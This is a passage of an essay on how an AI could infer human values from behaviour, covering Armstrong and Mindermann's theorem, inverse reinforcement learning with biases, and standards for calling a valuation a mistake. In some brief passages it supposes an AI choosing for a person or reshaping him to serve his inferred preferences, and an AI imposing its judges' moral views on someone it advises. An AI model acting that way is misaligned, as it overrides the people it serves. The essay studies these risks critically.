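| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes what he values more | Bring him cake |
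| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever his values are | Nothing in particular, since he values nothing |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes what he values less | Bring him salad and keep cake away from him |
| Tempted | 0.3 | 1 | Adds 1 to cake for its immediate taste, then takes the higher total | Bring him salad and keep cake out of sight |

On the last account, the cake scores 1.3 when he chooses and beats the salad, even though each slice leaves him 0.7 worse off by his own values. The first three accounts follow a method from Armstrong and Mindermann that works for any policy.

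A few more observations would help a little. In the morning, when no taste is immediate, the waiter could ask the man what he wants that evening. The rational man would order cake and the tempted man would order salad. Suppose he orders salad, then takes the cake when both arrive. These choices fit the temptation account, but they also fit a man who values cake at 1 and salad at 0.3, and who adds 1 to salad when ordering ahead because it makes him feel virtuous. Salad then wins by 1.3 to 1 in the morning, and cake wins by 1 to 0.3 in the evening. Both accounts predict all his choices, but his mistake is taking the cake under the first and ordering the salad under the second.

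Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves values uncertain in other ways. Some of this uncertainty is harmless, such as being unable to tell a reward function from the same function with every number doubled. Uncertainty can also arise because an observer has seen too few situations, in which case they can observe more. The uncertainty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe matters, and observing more situations may not remove it.

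### Playing safe

An AI that couldn't tell these accounts apart might try to choose something acceptable on all of them. Say that it has to pick the man's dinner, and that he values either cake at 1 and salad at 0, or the reverse. If it serves cake with probability q, its expected regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best it could have done for him, is

1 − q if he values cake, and q if he values salad.

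Whatever q is, one of these is at least ½, and the worst possible regret is 1. The general theorem is that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the greatest regret possible. This describes the worst case and gives no reason to think it likely. Armstrong and Mindermann take the theorem from work on corrupted reward signals by Tom Everitt and colleagues. One of the conference reviewers of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) thought that adapting the theorem had taken little work, and that the important part of the paper was its argument about simplicity.

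An AI that was sure of one account could be dangerous in another way. If it accepted the temptation account, it could gain the man 0.7 a meal by choosing for him, or by changing him into someone who always chose salad. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They add that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination. An AI would therefore need to know whether the man values choosing his own dinner, and it could not learn this from his choice of cake.

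### Why simplicity does not settle it

Hardly anyone would believe that the man hates cake and consistently chooses what he hates, because the account seems contrived. Scientists generally prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence. An exact form of this preference, known as Occam's razor, measures a theory's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the theory's initial probability.

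Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all the man's behaviour is a million bits long. A planner and reward function together can't be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function also reproduces his behaviour. The indifferent account, on which he wants nothing, needs the million bits plus a brief instruction to ignore the reward function, so it is almost as short as any account could be. The same is true of an account on which he values doing exactly what he does and so never makes a mistake. Occam's razor therefore does little to exclude either account.

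Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account would be considerably longer. Take the students whose social security numbers affected what they offered for wine and chocolates. A program that reproduces their behaviour has to get the prices right. A sensible account of their values also needs additional information: how much of each price was bias, for each student and each product. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their argument is mostly qualitative. The reviewer who praised the part on simplicity initially called a key assumption about this additional information unjustified, but later found their explanation convincing.

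A good objection to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is that a person's wants and biases presumably cause their behaviour, so describing them might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour, much as the laws of physics are a short way to describe the motions of the planets. The indifferent account would then be longer, because it would have to contain the sensible account and add an instruction to ignore the result. Their argument does not rule this out. But the objection requires the brain to divide fairly neatly into wants and a planner. If the shortest description of a brain has many interacting parts, somebody must decide which of them count as wants.

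Reversed accounts are harder to dismiss. They put a minus sign in front of all of a person's values and have the planner choose the worst option instead of the best. The behaviour is unchanged, and the program grows by only a few bits. Even ten extra bits would make the reversed account about a thousand times less probable, but program length depends on the programming language, and a ten-bit difference in one language can disappear or favour the reversed account in another. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could design a language in which the correct account is the single symbol 0 and every other account is enormously long. Simplicity would then give the right answer only because the designer had built it into the language. They describe which languages are reasonable as a long-standing open problem. They also argue that complexity measures that count a program's running time do not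 solve the problem.

Physicists can tolerate a similar ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Any experiment that refuted this theory would also refute general relativity, and an engineer could use either one to calculate a satellite's orbit. Two accounts of a person's values can also make identical predictions, but an AI might do opposite things depending on which account it acted on.

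According to a comment under the post, an AI might conclude that a woman who drinks coffee every morning would prefer not to need it, and help her cut down. By similar reasoning, it might conclude that she is making a mistake by not taking heroin, since she would want it once she had tried it. Most people find the first conclusion reasonable and the second monstrous. Her behaviour cannot explain the difference, because she drinks coffee and avoids heroin whether or not these choices are mistakes. Wentworth and Lorell's compression test had the same problem with the man who took a drug every evening.

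Armstrong and Mindermann say the AI lacks a normative assumption, which is a belief about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply one. They see their result as a case of Hume's gap between is and ought. They also think a few simple assumptions, combined with data, might be enough, which leaves the practical question of where to get those assumptions.

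### Looking inside the head

The theorem ignores the planner's internal workings, but scientists can study brains as well as behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility using a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one hand that Bob could plausibly hold would beat it. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Both explanations predict that she will call, even though they give her opposite values.

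If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might solve the puzzle. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. We could tell what she wanted by seeing which procedure she used, provided we knew that a given pattern in her brain stood for "chance of winning".

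This escape works better than the theorem alone might suggest. For example, evidence about the brain could exclude the indifferent account of the man and his cake if it showed him comparing the two dishes before choosing. It would help much less with temptation. Suppose a scanner found one process that rates salad at 1 and cake at 0.3, and another that adds 1 for something sweet within reach. Those numbers match the temptation account, but one could equally say that he values both health and pleasure, and that pleasure usually wins. The scan can show that there are two processes, but not that only one of them reflects his values and the other interferes with it. Sotala had to make the same kind of choice between liking and wanting.

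Researchers could try to use evolution to choose, but Armstrong and Mindermann say this seems extremely difficult in practice. Many apparent biases, such as grabbing the sweetest thing in reach, could be sensible shortcuts for a creature with limited time to think, living as human ancestors did. If researchers knew which surroundings a person's planner suited, they could work backwards to the goals it served. Armstrong and Mindermann also object that this assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

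Part of this reply does not apply to Dearnaley, because he identifies values with the preferences that evolution produced, not with leaving descendants. But he still needs to divide adaptations into values and parts of the planner. The pull of something sweet within reach is an evolved influence on which outcomes people choose, so it seems to count as a value by his definition, but it is a bias under the temptation account. An AI could not choose between these descriptions just by knowing why the pull evolved.

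### What people assume about one another

People regularly distinguish values from mistakes in each other's behaviour, and they often agree. For example, when a man slips on ice, observers assume he did not want to fall. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn by observation. An AI could try to learn these assumptions from the judgements people make.

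This is the most promising way around the problem, and a language model trained on human writing has presumably learned many such judgements already. One weakness is that the judgements vary more than the example of the ice suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also change how people judge their own values. People are likely to agree about slips and falls but not about the cases where an AI most needs guidance, such as how many hours Marta should work.

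The other weakness is that a judgement is also behaviour. When the man's sister says that he doesn't really want all that cake, she may be reporting what she has noticed, repeating a diet book or trying to annoy him. To treat her remark as evidence, the AI has to assume something about how people's opinions affect what they say. It could ask a third person whether the sister is reliable, and then a fourth about the third. At some point its builders have to decide that certain judgements, made in certain conditions, count as evidence. That is reasonable, and much easier than writing down every bias by hand, but it is still an assumption about whom to believe.

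### Values that explain other values

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx assumes instead that people's values fit together rationally. His *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) starts from the fact that people care about many things they never have a chance to show they care about. For example, he is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron whom he has never met would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things that nearly everyone values, such as health, rather than from watching the cousin avoid scorpions.

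His formula makes the inference exact. The value of an outcome is whatever it is worth for its own sake, plus the difference it makes, in the person's own opinion, to the chances of other outcomes the person cares about. Take Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine, and add some invented numbers. She values having flu at −100 and staying well at 0, and she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. If the vaccine is worth nothing in itself, its value to her is

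(0.05 × −100) − (0.20 × −100) = −5 + 20 = 15.

If she thought that she was immune already, it would be worth nothing.

An AI that recorded only that Miriam chose the injection might conclude that she enjoys injections and offer her another. If it knew why she chose it, it could infer that she would also like her colleagues to stay at home when they have flu. Like Sotala, de Font-Reaulx objects that ordinary utility functions leave out such reasons. He thinks an AI could use the same kind of inference to predict how people would feel about catastrophes that have never happened.

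This helps a great deal with extending a person's values to new cases, but less with separating values from mistakes, because it assumes that people value things in proportion to what they expect from them. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though an attractive one. It also treats every mistake as a false belief. If Miriam is wrong about the vaccine, the formula shows how her valuation would change if she were corrected. But what she values for its own sake is a given number in the formula, which provides no way for that number to be wrong. De Font-Reaulx does not settle even what an AI should do about a smoker who smokes only because he falsely believes it is harmless.

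### Attempts to model the mistakes

Machine-learning researchers have tried to make progress by building assumptions into their systems. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two approaches, one that adds details about human biases by hand and one that learns the biases from data.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) is an early example of the first approach. Its program uses a model of temptation called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, a person who discounts this way takes the $100, because the $110 counts for only $55. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the same person prefers the $110, since 110/32 is more than 100/31. Thirty days later, when the $100 is available at once, the person switches to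 it.

The program analysed the routes that simulated people took to lunch. One set off towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passed a doughnut shop and went in. Another took a longer route that avoided the shop. The program could explain the first walker as someone who preferred the café but did not foresee the temptation, and the second as someone who did foresee it. In a further case, a walker ended up at a doughnut shop on two days out of three. A standard method would infer a taste for doughnuts, but the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café.

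Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the two walks, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. This is good evidence that people share the assumption built into the program. It can't show that the assumption was correct, because the walkers were drawings and had no values to check it against. The figure of 0.59 is also not far from 0.5, which is reasonable given how little evidence three lunches provide.

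The second approach is more ambitious because it doesn't require anyone to list the biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some overconfident and some easily tempted, and half of the twelve kinds also moved partly at random. The researchers then inferred the rewards from the agents' movements and measured how well an ideal planner would score on the true rewards if it planned using the inferred ones.

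| What the system assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses perfectly | 67% |
| The agent chooses well, with random slips | 80% |
| The agent's true rewards are known for 7,000 of 8,000 examples | 90% |
| The agent is close to rational, with details to be learned | 86% |
| Nothing about how rational the agent is | 3% |

The last row is close to what we would expect from the theorem. With no assumption about how rational the agents were, the system learned almost nothing about what they wanted, even from thousands of examples. It did best when it was given the true rewards in most of the examples. Shah and colleagues could supply those rewards because they had invented the agents, but nobody has them for human beings.

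Learning the planner also had a drawback, because the neural network planned only approximately. For agents that chose perfectly, an exact planning method recovered 98% of the reward and the learned planner 87%. When those agents made random slips, the exact method fell to 9% because it treated the slips as deliberate choices, while the learned planner reached 91%. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need to combine some built-in known biases with some freedom to learn. They tested only simulated agents, each with the same bias in every task, and people's biases are unlikely to be that consistent.

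Biases can sometimes help an observer learn what an agent values. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a dangerous hole, with two possible prizes. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so an observer learns nothing about which it prefers. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger prize. This helps the observer infer its preferences, but only if the observer knows that the agent is overoptimistic. Otherwise, the observer may conclude that the agent doesn't mind falling into the hole.

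How accurate does a model of human bias have to be? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that very small errors can be enough to ruin the result. One of their theorems concerns γ, the number in the value function that discounts later rewards. The following deal shows why it matters. You receive 90 on entering a room and pay 100 on leaving it one step later. If γ is 0.90, the deal is worth

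90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0,

so it makes no difference to what you do. An observer who assumes that your γ is 0.90 can't tell whether your values include such a deal, or one with sums a million times larger, because every version is worth nothing. But if your γ is really 0.91, the deal is worth −1, and the larger one is worth minus a million. The observer's tiny mistake about your patience therefore allows a huge mistake about what you want.

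Skalse and Abate prove that this happens however small the error in γ is, for all the standard models of behaviour. A similar result holds for errors about how the person's actions affect the world. Misjudging how noisy a person's choices are does no harm in the standard model with random slips. These results concern the worst case, and a typical error may do much less damage. Skalse and Abate also suggest that limiting the reward functions under consideration might help, since few people's values include million-point penalties for leaving rooms. But excluding such values in advance requires an assumption about what people want.

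*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that the person is already competent, and considers an observer watching someone who is still learning what to do. In one version, the learner has "no regret", meaning that the average gap between the learner's results and those of the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, the learner's choices approach those of the standard model, in which a person chooses well apart from random slips. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the learner's preferences and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

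This model describes a new cook or a beginner at chess better than the older models did, because it doesn't count early mistakes as preferences. It assumes that people learn to choose well over time, rather than that they always do. But a man who is disgusted by his first cigarette and smokes twenty a day a year later has also settled into a steady pattern, so an observer using this model would infer that he gradually found out what he likes.

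### Perfect prediction

Perhaps an AI could skip the planner and the reward function and simply learn to predict people. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents a single model meant to predict and simulate human behaviour in any domain. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of data on people's choices in many psychology experiments.

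According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), the model does remarkably well on tests that its makers designed, and its internal representations matched human behaviour more closely as training went on. The makers regard it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. The paper raises theoretical objections to the model. It describes an inference from the fact that the model reproduces people's behaviour to the claim that it shares the mechanisms behind that behaviour, and this inference is open to doubt. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) also concerns the limits of prediction as a form of explanation in cognitive science.

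The dispute is about whether Centaur explains how people think, but an AI that has to serve people faces a further difficulty. Even a successor to Centaur that predicted behavior perfectly would have only what Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer from the start. It would predict that the man takes the cake, but the rational, indifferent, perverse and tempted accounts all predict that too, so the prediction would not show which account is right.

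A good predictor would still be very useful. It could forecast what the man would say about his dinners in a month, whether he would pay the waiter to stop bringing cake, and what his friends would think of his choices. Researchers could run thousands of such questions without having to ask anyone. But suppose it forecast that he would regret the cake if his doctor asked and defend it if his oldest friend asked over dessert. The AI would still have to decide which answer to act on.

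## Which standard makes a valuation a mistake

An AI needs a standard of error to choose between the man's two opinions of his evening cake. It could judge his wish for cake by what the appetite evolved to do, how much he enjoys the cake, whether the wish fits with his other wishes, what he would think after careful reflection, or what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts. These standards agree about some valuations but not others.

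### Standards based on the person

By the standard of experienced liking, valuing something is a mistake if having it feels worse than the person expected. A man who saves for ten years to buy a sports car and finds it dull to drive has made such a mistake, and so has anyone who acts on a craving that no longer brings pleasure. But a woman may nurse her dying father through a winter, find it more exhausting and less tender than she had hoped, and still be right to have valued doing it. The standard also implies that valuing a drug is not a mistake if the drug is as pleasant as its users expect.

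By the standard of consistency, a person is mistaken if their valuations cannot all guide their actions together. Clara prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Berlin, and Berlin to Rome. She has a ticket to Berlin and will pay €10 to exchange any ticket for one she prefers. She swaps Berlin for Paris, Paris for Rome, and Rome for Berlin, which leaves her with her original ticket and €30 less. At least one of her preferences must be wrong, but dropping any of the three would stop the losses, so she can't use consistency to decide which to drop. A person can also become consistent by making the wrong change. A man who wants heroin and wants to quit can become consistent by quitting, or by no longer caring about his job, his health and his children.

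The standard of the person's own reflection counts a valuation as mistaken if the person, judging by their own values, would reject it after careful thought. It applies to the smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke, and to the woman who realises she distrusts a colleague only because of his accent. It works less well when the person's values have changed. Franklin-Hall describes Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and has been reasonably content in a care home for two years, and asks whether his former values should still guide decisions made for him. Suppose a man in his position had been a strict vegetarian all his life and now enjoys the home's beef stew. Before his illness, he would have called this enjoyment a mistake, and now he may be unable to reflect on it at all.

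Railton's full-information standard identifies mistakes that reflection misses. Lonnie could have thought about his glass of milk all evening without discovering that he was dehydrated. There are doubts about whether anyone could absorb so much information. Even if someone could, a want would not count as a mistake under this standard if knowing all the facts left it unchanged. Chang's narcissist, for example, might go on putting himself first however much he knew.

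### What observers think a person wants deep down

People often apply the reflection standard on someone else's behalf. A daughter may say that deep down her father wants to stop drinking, and an AI that learns from human judgements will learn from many remarks like hers. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that such judgements depend partly on the observer's own morals. Their participants were more likely to see a person's "true self" in behaviour they considered good than in behaviour they considered bad.

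In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the experiments with 803 Americans. The originals had 130 and 201 participants. In the first experiment, people read short descriptions of someone whose behavior had changed. Four of the changes were for the better, four for the worse, and four neutral, such as a change in the kind of computer the person preferred. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" made up of things learned from others, or from neither.

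On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. When the change concerned alcoholism, 267 of 408 people saw the true self in a change for the better, while 139 of 395 saw it in a change for the worse. The difference disappeared for the treatment of a romantic partner and reversed for a boss, with 180 of 408 people seeing the true self in the improvement and 233 of 395 seeing it in the decline.

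The second experiment compared changes that liberals tend to welcome, such as a sexist person becoming egalitarian, with changes that conservatives tend to welcome, such as an atheist becoming religious. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much each change came from something deep within the person.

| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
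| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Lee and Feldman measured the effects by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. The effect of good and bad changes was 0.20, down from 0.39 in the original, while the effect of politics was 0.35, up from 0.04. They also cite earlier studies with related designs, which found that people across age groups and cultures tend to see the true self as good.

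The first experiment does not prove that the observers were biased, because most people who stop drinking probably wanted to stop, and it is sensible to guess the same about a stranger. The second is harder to explain this way, because liberals and conservatives read the same descriptions and disagreed about which changes reflected what the person wanted deep down. One of the conservative changes was from homosexuality to heterosexuality. An AI that learned what people want deep down from conservative judges might tell a gay man that he didn't really want the life he had, and one that learned from liberal judges might tell a newly religious man the same. Either AI would present its judges' moral views as facts about the person it was advising.

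### How a biological function can fail

Biological function is the standard that a science could most plausibly supply, because biologists already use it to identify failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joe, whose pineal gland is too damaged to secrete the hormone melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still the gland's function, so we can say the gland is malfunctioning.

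The dominant philosophical theory explains this through history. According to a definition that the philosopher Karen Neander gave in 1991, an organ has the function of doing Z if three things are true:

1. Organs of the same type did Z in the animal's ancestors.
2. Doing Z contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness.
3. That contribution caused natural selection to favour the genes that produce the organ.

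Ancestral hearts pumped blood and also made a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped, so a heart works properly when it pumps, whether or not it thumps.

A definition based only on what a thing does now has trouble allowing for failure. For example, if a thought is about whatever causes it, every apparent mistake turns out to be correct. When Joan sees a small fox at dusk and thinks, "There's a cat," the fox caused her thought, so the thought must have meant "cat or small fox" all along, and she was right. Defining people's values as whatever they choose has the same problem, because any choice that looks like a mistake would fit their values by definition.

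Neander and the philosopher Ruth Millikan avoid the problem by defining what a thought is about partly in terms of functions. If the function of Joan's cat thought is to keep track of cats, then a fox that triggers it causes an error, which philosophers call misrepresentation. A theory of value errors might treat feelings similarly. The pleasure of sweetness would represent something like "this will nourish you", which is false of a diet drink.

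This step needs its own defence because desires, unlike beliefs, are satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false. A person who wants a diet drink and gets one has a satisfied desire. Finding an error here requires assuming that the pleasure also represents a fact about the drink, but it may only make the drinker take another sip. Even if pleasure does represent facts, defenders of these theories treat functions as purely descriptive norms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" remains.

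Which valuations count as errors under this standard also depends on which period of selection determines a trait's function. Selection shaped the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are defective because they don't let it fly. Some theorists therefore count only recent selection. On their view, if a taste for sweetness had only harmed people for many generations, it would no longer have a function, and an AI could not call it a misfire.

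Other theorists allow learning to create functions. This would give the tailor's love of neat stitching a function even though it isn't an adaptation, which helps account for values that Dearnaley's definition leaves out. But it would also give addictive habits a function. If a habit survives because it leads to a dose of heroin, then learning selected the habit for getting heroin, and every dose fulfills its function.

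### Why the frog's snap has more than one description

Frogs snap at small dark things that move across their field of vision. In a pond this usually gets them a fly, but in a laboratory a frog will also snap at a moving pellet that it can't digest. Whether the frog has made an error depends on how one describes the function of its response. The snap has failed if its function is to catch food, but not if its function is to catch small dark moving things.

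The frog's history doesn't settle whether the target of its snapping is small dark moving things, flies or food. Ancestral frogs that snapped at small dark moving things were usually snapping at flies and food too, so selection favoured snapping at all three. Human responses are ambiguous in the same way.

| Response | If its function is to | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for sweetness | Get nourishment | Both a diet drink and a harmful excess of sugar defeat it |
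| Liking for sweetness | Get sugar | A diet drink defeats it, but an excess of sugar doesn't |
| Liking for sweetness | Find sweet tastes | Neither defeats it |
| Sexual desire | Produce children | Contraception defeats it |
| Sexual desire | Bring about sex | Contraception doesn't defeat it |
| Parental care | Raise one's own kin | Adopting an unrelated child defeats it |
| Parental care | Raise the children in one's home | Adoption fulfils it |

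PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* lists this indeterminacy as the main objection to theories that derive content from function, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* is one of many attempts to solve it. According to *A Study and Explanation of the Teleological Theory of Mental Content*, Millikan's solution is to determine what a signal means by looking at the systems that use it. A frog's stomach can use only food, so the signal means food, and signaling at a pellet is an error. Neander looks instead at what the animal's senses can detect. Toads have cells that respond to worm-like shapes in motion, and on her view these cells represent the shape and movement, not prey.

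Both solutions are reasonable ways to explain how frogs and toads find food. Applied to people, Millikan's approach would probably count enjoying a diet drink as an error, since the body can't live on it, while Neander's probably would not, since the tongue has correctly detected sweetness. The arguments for each approach concern what best explains an animal's behaviour, and they give no obvious grounds for deciding whether a person is wrong to enjoy a diet drink. An engineer who picked one of these approaches for an AI would be choosing which human pleasures to call mistakes, perhaps without noticing.

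### Contraception and adoption

If the function of sexual desire is to produce children, a couple who use contraception deliberately defeat that function, but few people would call this a mistake.

Adopting an unrelated child looks even worse from the point of view of the genes. Biologists calculate that helping a relative increases the helper's inclusive fitness if

rB > C,

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper (both counted in offspring), and r measures how closely the two are related. It is ½ for a person's own child, ¼ for a niece and 0 for an unrelated child. When r is 0, the left side is 0 however much the child benefits, so any cost is too high, unless the help brings the parents some other return. A biologist would say that a warbler feeding a cuckoo chick has been fooled, and the same formula covers the adoptive parents. The parents, of course, know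 perfectly well whose child it is.

Dearnaley can reply that he defines human values as adaptations, not as fitness, so the couple's values include sex, closeness and however many children they want. The LessWrong entry *Evolutionary Psychology* likewise describes people as "poorly optimized to reproduce". On this view, neither contraception nor adoption is an error, because contraception lets the couple satisfy their evolved wants and adoption satisfies an evolved wish to care for a child.

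The reply works for these cases, but it also rules out Dearnaley's standard example of an error. A love of sugar is an adaptation too, and a box of doughnuts satisfies it. To call the love of sugar maladaptive, he has to compare its effects with something other than the want itself.

If the standard is fitness in today's conditions, contraception is a far bigger error than eating doughnuts. A man who develops diabetes at sixty from eating doughnuts, after raising three children, may lose few descendants or none. A couple who have two children instead of six because they use contraception lose two-thirds of their possible offspring. Dearnaley also mentions the values people would have if they had fully evolved for modern life. This standard has the same problem, because people who evolved for thousands of generations with contraception available would mostly descend from those who disliked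 using it or badly wanted large families.

Dearnaley points out in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* that the sugar eaters also don't want to die. Their love of sugar conflicts with another of their wants, whereas the couple's contraception conflicts with none. This is the right way to distinguish the cases, but it comes from consistency and reflection. Evolution explains why people have both an appetite for sugar and a wish to live, but the wish to live counts for more only because people rank it higher. Dearnaley holds that the capacity to reflect is itself an adaptation, but so is the sweet tooth, so having evolved can't be why reflection should take priority over it.

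Dearnaley's most detailed example of a misfire raises the same difficulty. People tend to feel moral concern for AI systems that talk like them. He argues that this concern evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, which have their own interests and can become allies. In his view, people who extend it to a machine built to serve them are applying it to the wrong kind of thing, which he calls a "maladaptive category error".

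Parental care evolved largely for dealings with one's own kin, so the same argument would make adoption a category error. Dearnaley could answer that adoption is harmless, while giving rights to powerful AI systems might lead to human extinction. He does argue that it might, and if his argument is sound, it's a strong reason for caution. But that argument is about harm, and it would be just as strong if the concern had evolved for machines.

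### Harmful dysfunction

Psychiatry has faced a similar problem in deciding which conditions are disorders. Jerome Wakefield proposed in 1992 that a mental disorder is a harmful dysfunction. A dysfunction is the failure of a mental system to do what natural selection shaped it to do, which Wakefield treats as a factual matter. Whether the result is harmful is a value judgement.

Each requirement excludes cases that the other would let in. A widow's grief makes her miserable, but her mind may be working as it should. An adult who never learned to read suffers real disadvantages, but his brain may have no fault. Someone with a small brain fault might lack the normal fear of snakes but never be worse off for it because he lives in a city without them. Wakefield would not diagnose any of these people with a disorder.

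Critics have attacked both halves. *Mental disorder as a Roschian concept* (1995) objects that many mental functions are neutral by-products of adaptations. Many people would call severe dyslexia a disorder, for example, but reading is not an adaptation, so Wakefield has to find some older function that has failed. Amoretti and Lalumera examine whether harm is necessary, and distinguish individual cases of a disorder from the general type. Someone with a mild case of a condition that usually causes great distress might not suffer from it at all, but a doctor might still want to say they have it. *Defining Mental Disorder*, a collection of philosophers' responses with Wakefield's replies, calls his proposal influential and says philosophers have been notably sceptical of it.

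The proposal is still instructive because it includes a value judgement, even though it is one of the best-known attempts to define disorder in terms of evolution. A parallel definition for values would count a valuation as an error if it both defeats its function and does harm. Overeating to the point of diabetes would then be an error, but contraception and adoption usually would not, since they harm nobody.

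The parallel definition has to include healthy mechanisms that misfire in unusual conditions. The frog that snaps at a pellet has excellent eyesight and the man who loves doughnuts has a normal appetite, so neither has a dysfunction in Wakefield's sense. The definition also misses harmful valuations that do what they evolved to do. If hostility to outsiders helped people's ancestors take land from their neighbours, it serves the same purpose when it leads a man to drive a family off its farm.

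### Addiction as several failures

Addiction is the strongest case for a science of value errors, because nearly everyone accepts that something goes wrong in it. The brain makes decisions through several processes, including planning, habit and the recognition of situations. *A unified framework for addiction* (2008), by David Redish, Steve Jensen and Adam Johnson, argues that each of these processes can fail in its own way and lead to addiction.

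Four people who take the same drug may have different problems. One plans his evening around it because he expects far more pleasure than it will bring. Another takes it out of habit, before thinking about whether she wants it. A third misreads her situation, like a gambler who sees a pattern in random losses. The fourth accurately predicts tonight's pleasure and next month's misery, but gives the misery too little weight.

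Reinforcement learning offers an exact picture of how a drug could corrupt a value function. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* describes models in which the brain's prediction errors, signals carried by the chemical dopamine, "hijack" decisions. Normally, the prediction error is the difference between the reward r that a person receives and the value V that they expected:

δ = r − V.

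Each experience moves V part of the way towards r. If a meal is worth 10, V rises until it reaches 10 and then stops, because there is no surprise left. A drug might also be worth 10 but act directly on the signal, so that δ never falls below 2. If the brain adds half of δ to V each time, V rises by at least 1 with every dose. Forty doses after it passes 10, V is above 50, and the person will give up things worth 40 for an experience worth 10.

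This is a clear value error by the standard of experienced liking, since the person keeps expecting five times what they get. The other failures need other standards. The habitual user may have no valuation to correct, because she acted before she formed one. To call a user's neglect of next month an error, we need a standard for how much weight next month deserves. A dying man, for example, may be right to care little about next year. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* also criticizes such models for reducing addiction to a malfunction, and says they may fit people's lived experience badly.

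Researchers dispute how separate the failures are. Ainslie argues in *Vulnerabilities to addiction must have their impact through the common currency* (2008) that they all have to work through discounted reward. If he is right, there may be several causes but only one kind of faulty valuation. Redish and his co-authors reply to such comments in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008). They accept that social conditions can create further vulnerabilities, and that more work is needed to find out whether their classification helps to identify and treat different groups of people with addictions.

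Addiction treatment provides some evidence that the kind of failure matters. In contingency management, a clinic gives people small rewards, often money, for staying off a drug. The usual explanation for its success is that the money competes with the drug. Regier and Redish (2015), in *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes*, calculate that the sums are too small to explain the success this way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a day's supply costs $50 and using it forfeits a $5 reward, which effectively raises the drug's price by 10%. If a 10% rise in price reduces use by 5%, the money should have little effect, yet the treatment is effective.

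Regier and Redish suggest that the offer works by making people deliberate. If so, some users could already choose differently when they stopped to think, which supports using these users' reflective judgement as the standard. The evidence is weaker for people who deliberate carefully and still choose the drug, because they may expect too much from it, or may know what it will do and prefer it.

### The same cases under each standard

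The table below applies the five standards to typical versions of five cases. It treats the most likely evolutionary explanation of each response as true, which favors the function standard.

| Case | Function | Experienced liking | Consistency | Own reflection | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid addiction | Error, as the drug triggers pleasure without the benefit pleasure evolved to mark | Error once the craving outlasts the pleasure | Error if the person also wants to stop | Error for most users | Error for nearly all users |
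| Contraception | Error if desire is for producing children | No error | No error if the couple want no more children | No error | Rarely an error |
| Adopting an unrelated child | Error if care is for raising kin | Depends how family life turns out | No error | No error | Rarely an error |
| Hostility to outsiders | No error if it evolved for fighting rivals | No error if it feels as good as expected | Error only if the person also values fairness to everyone | Varies | Varies |
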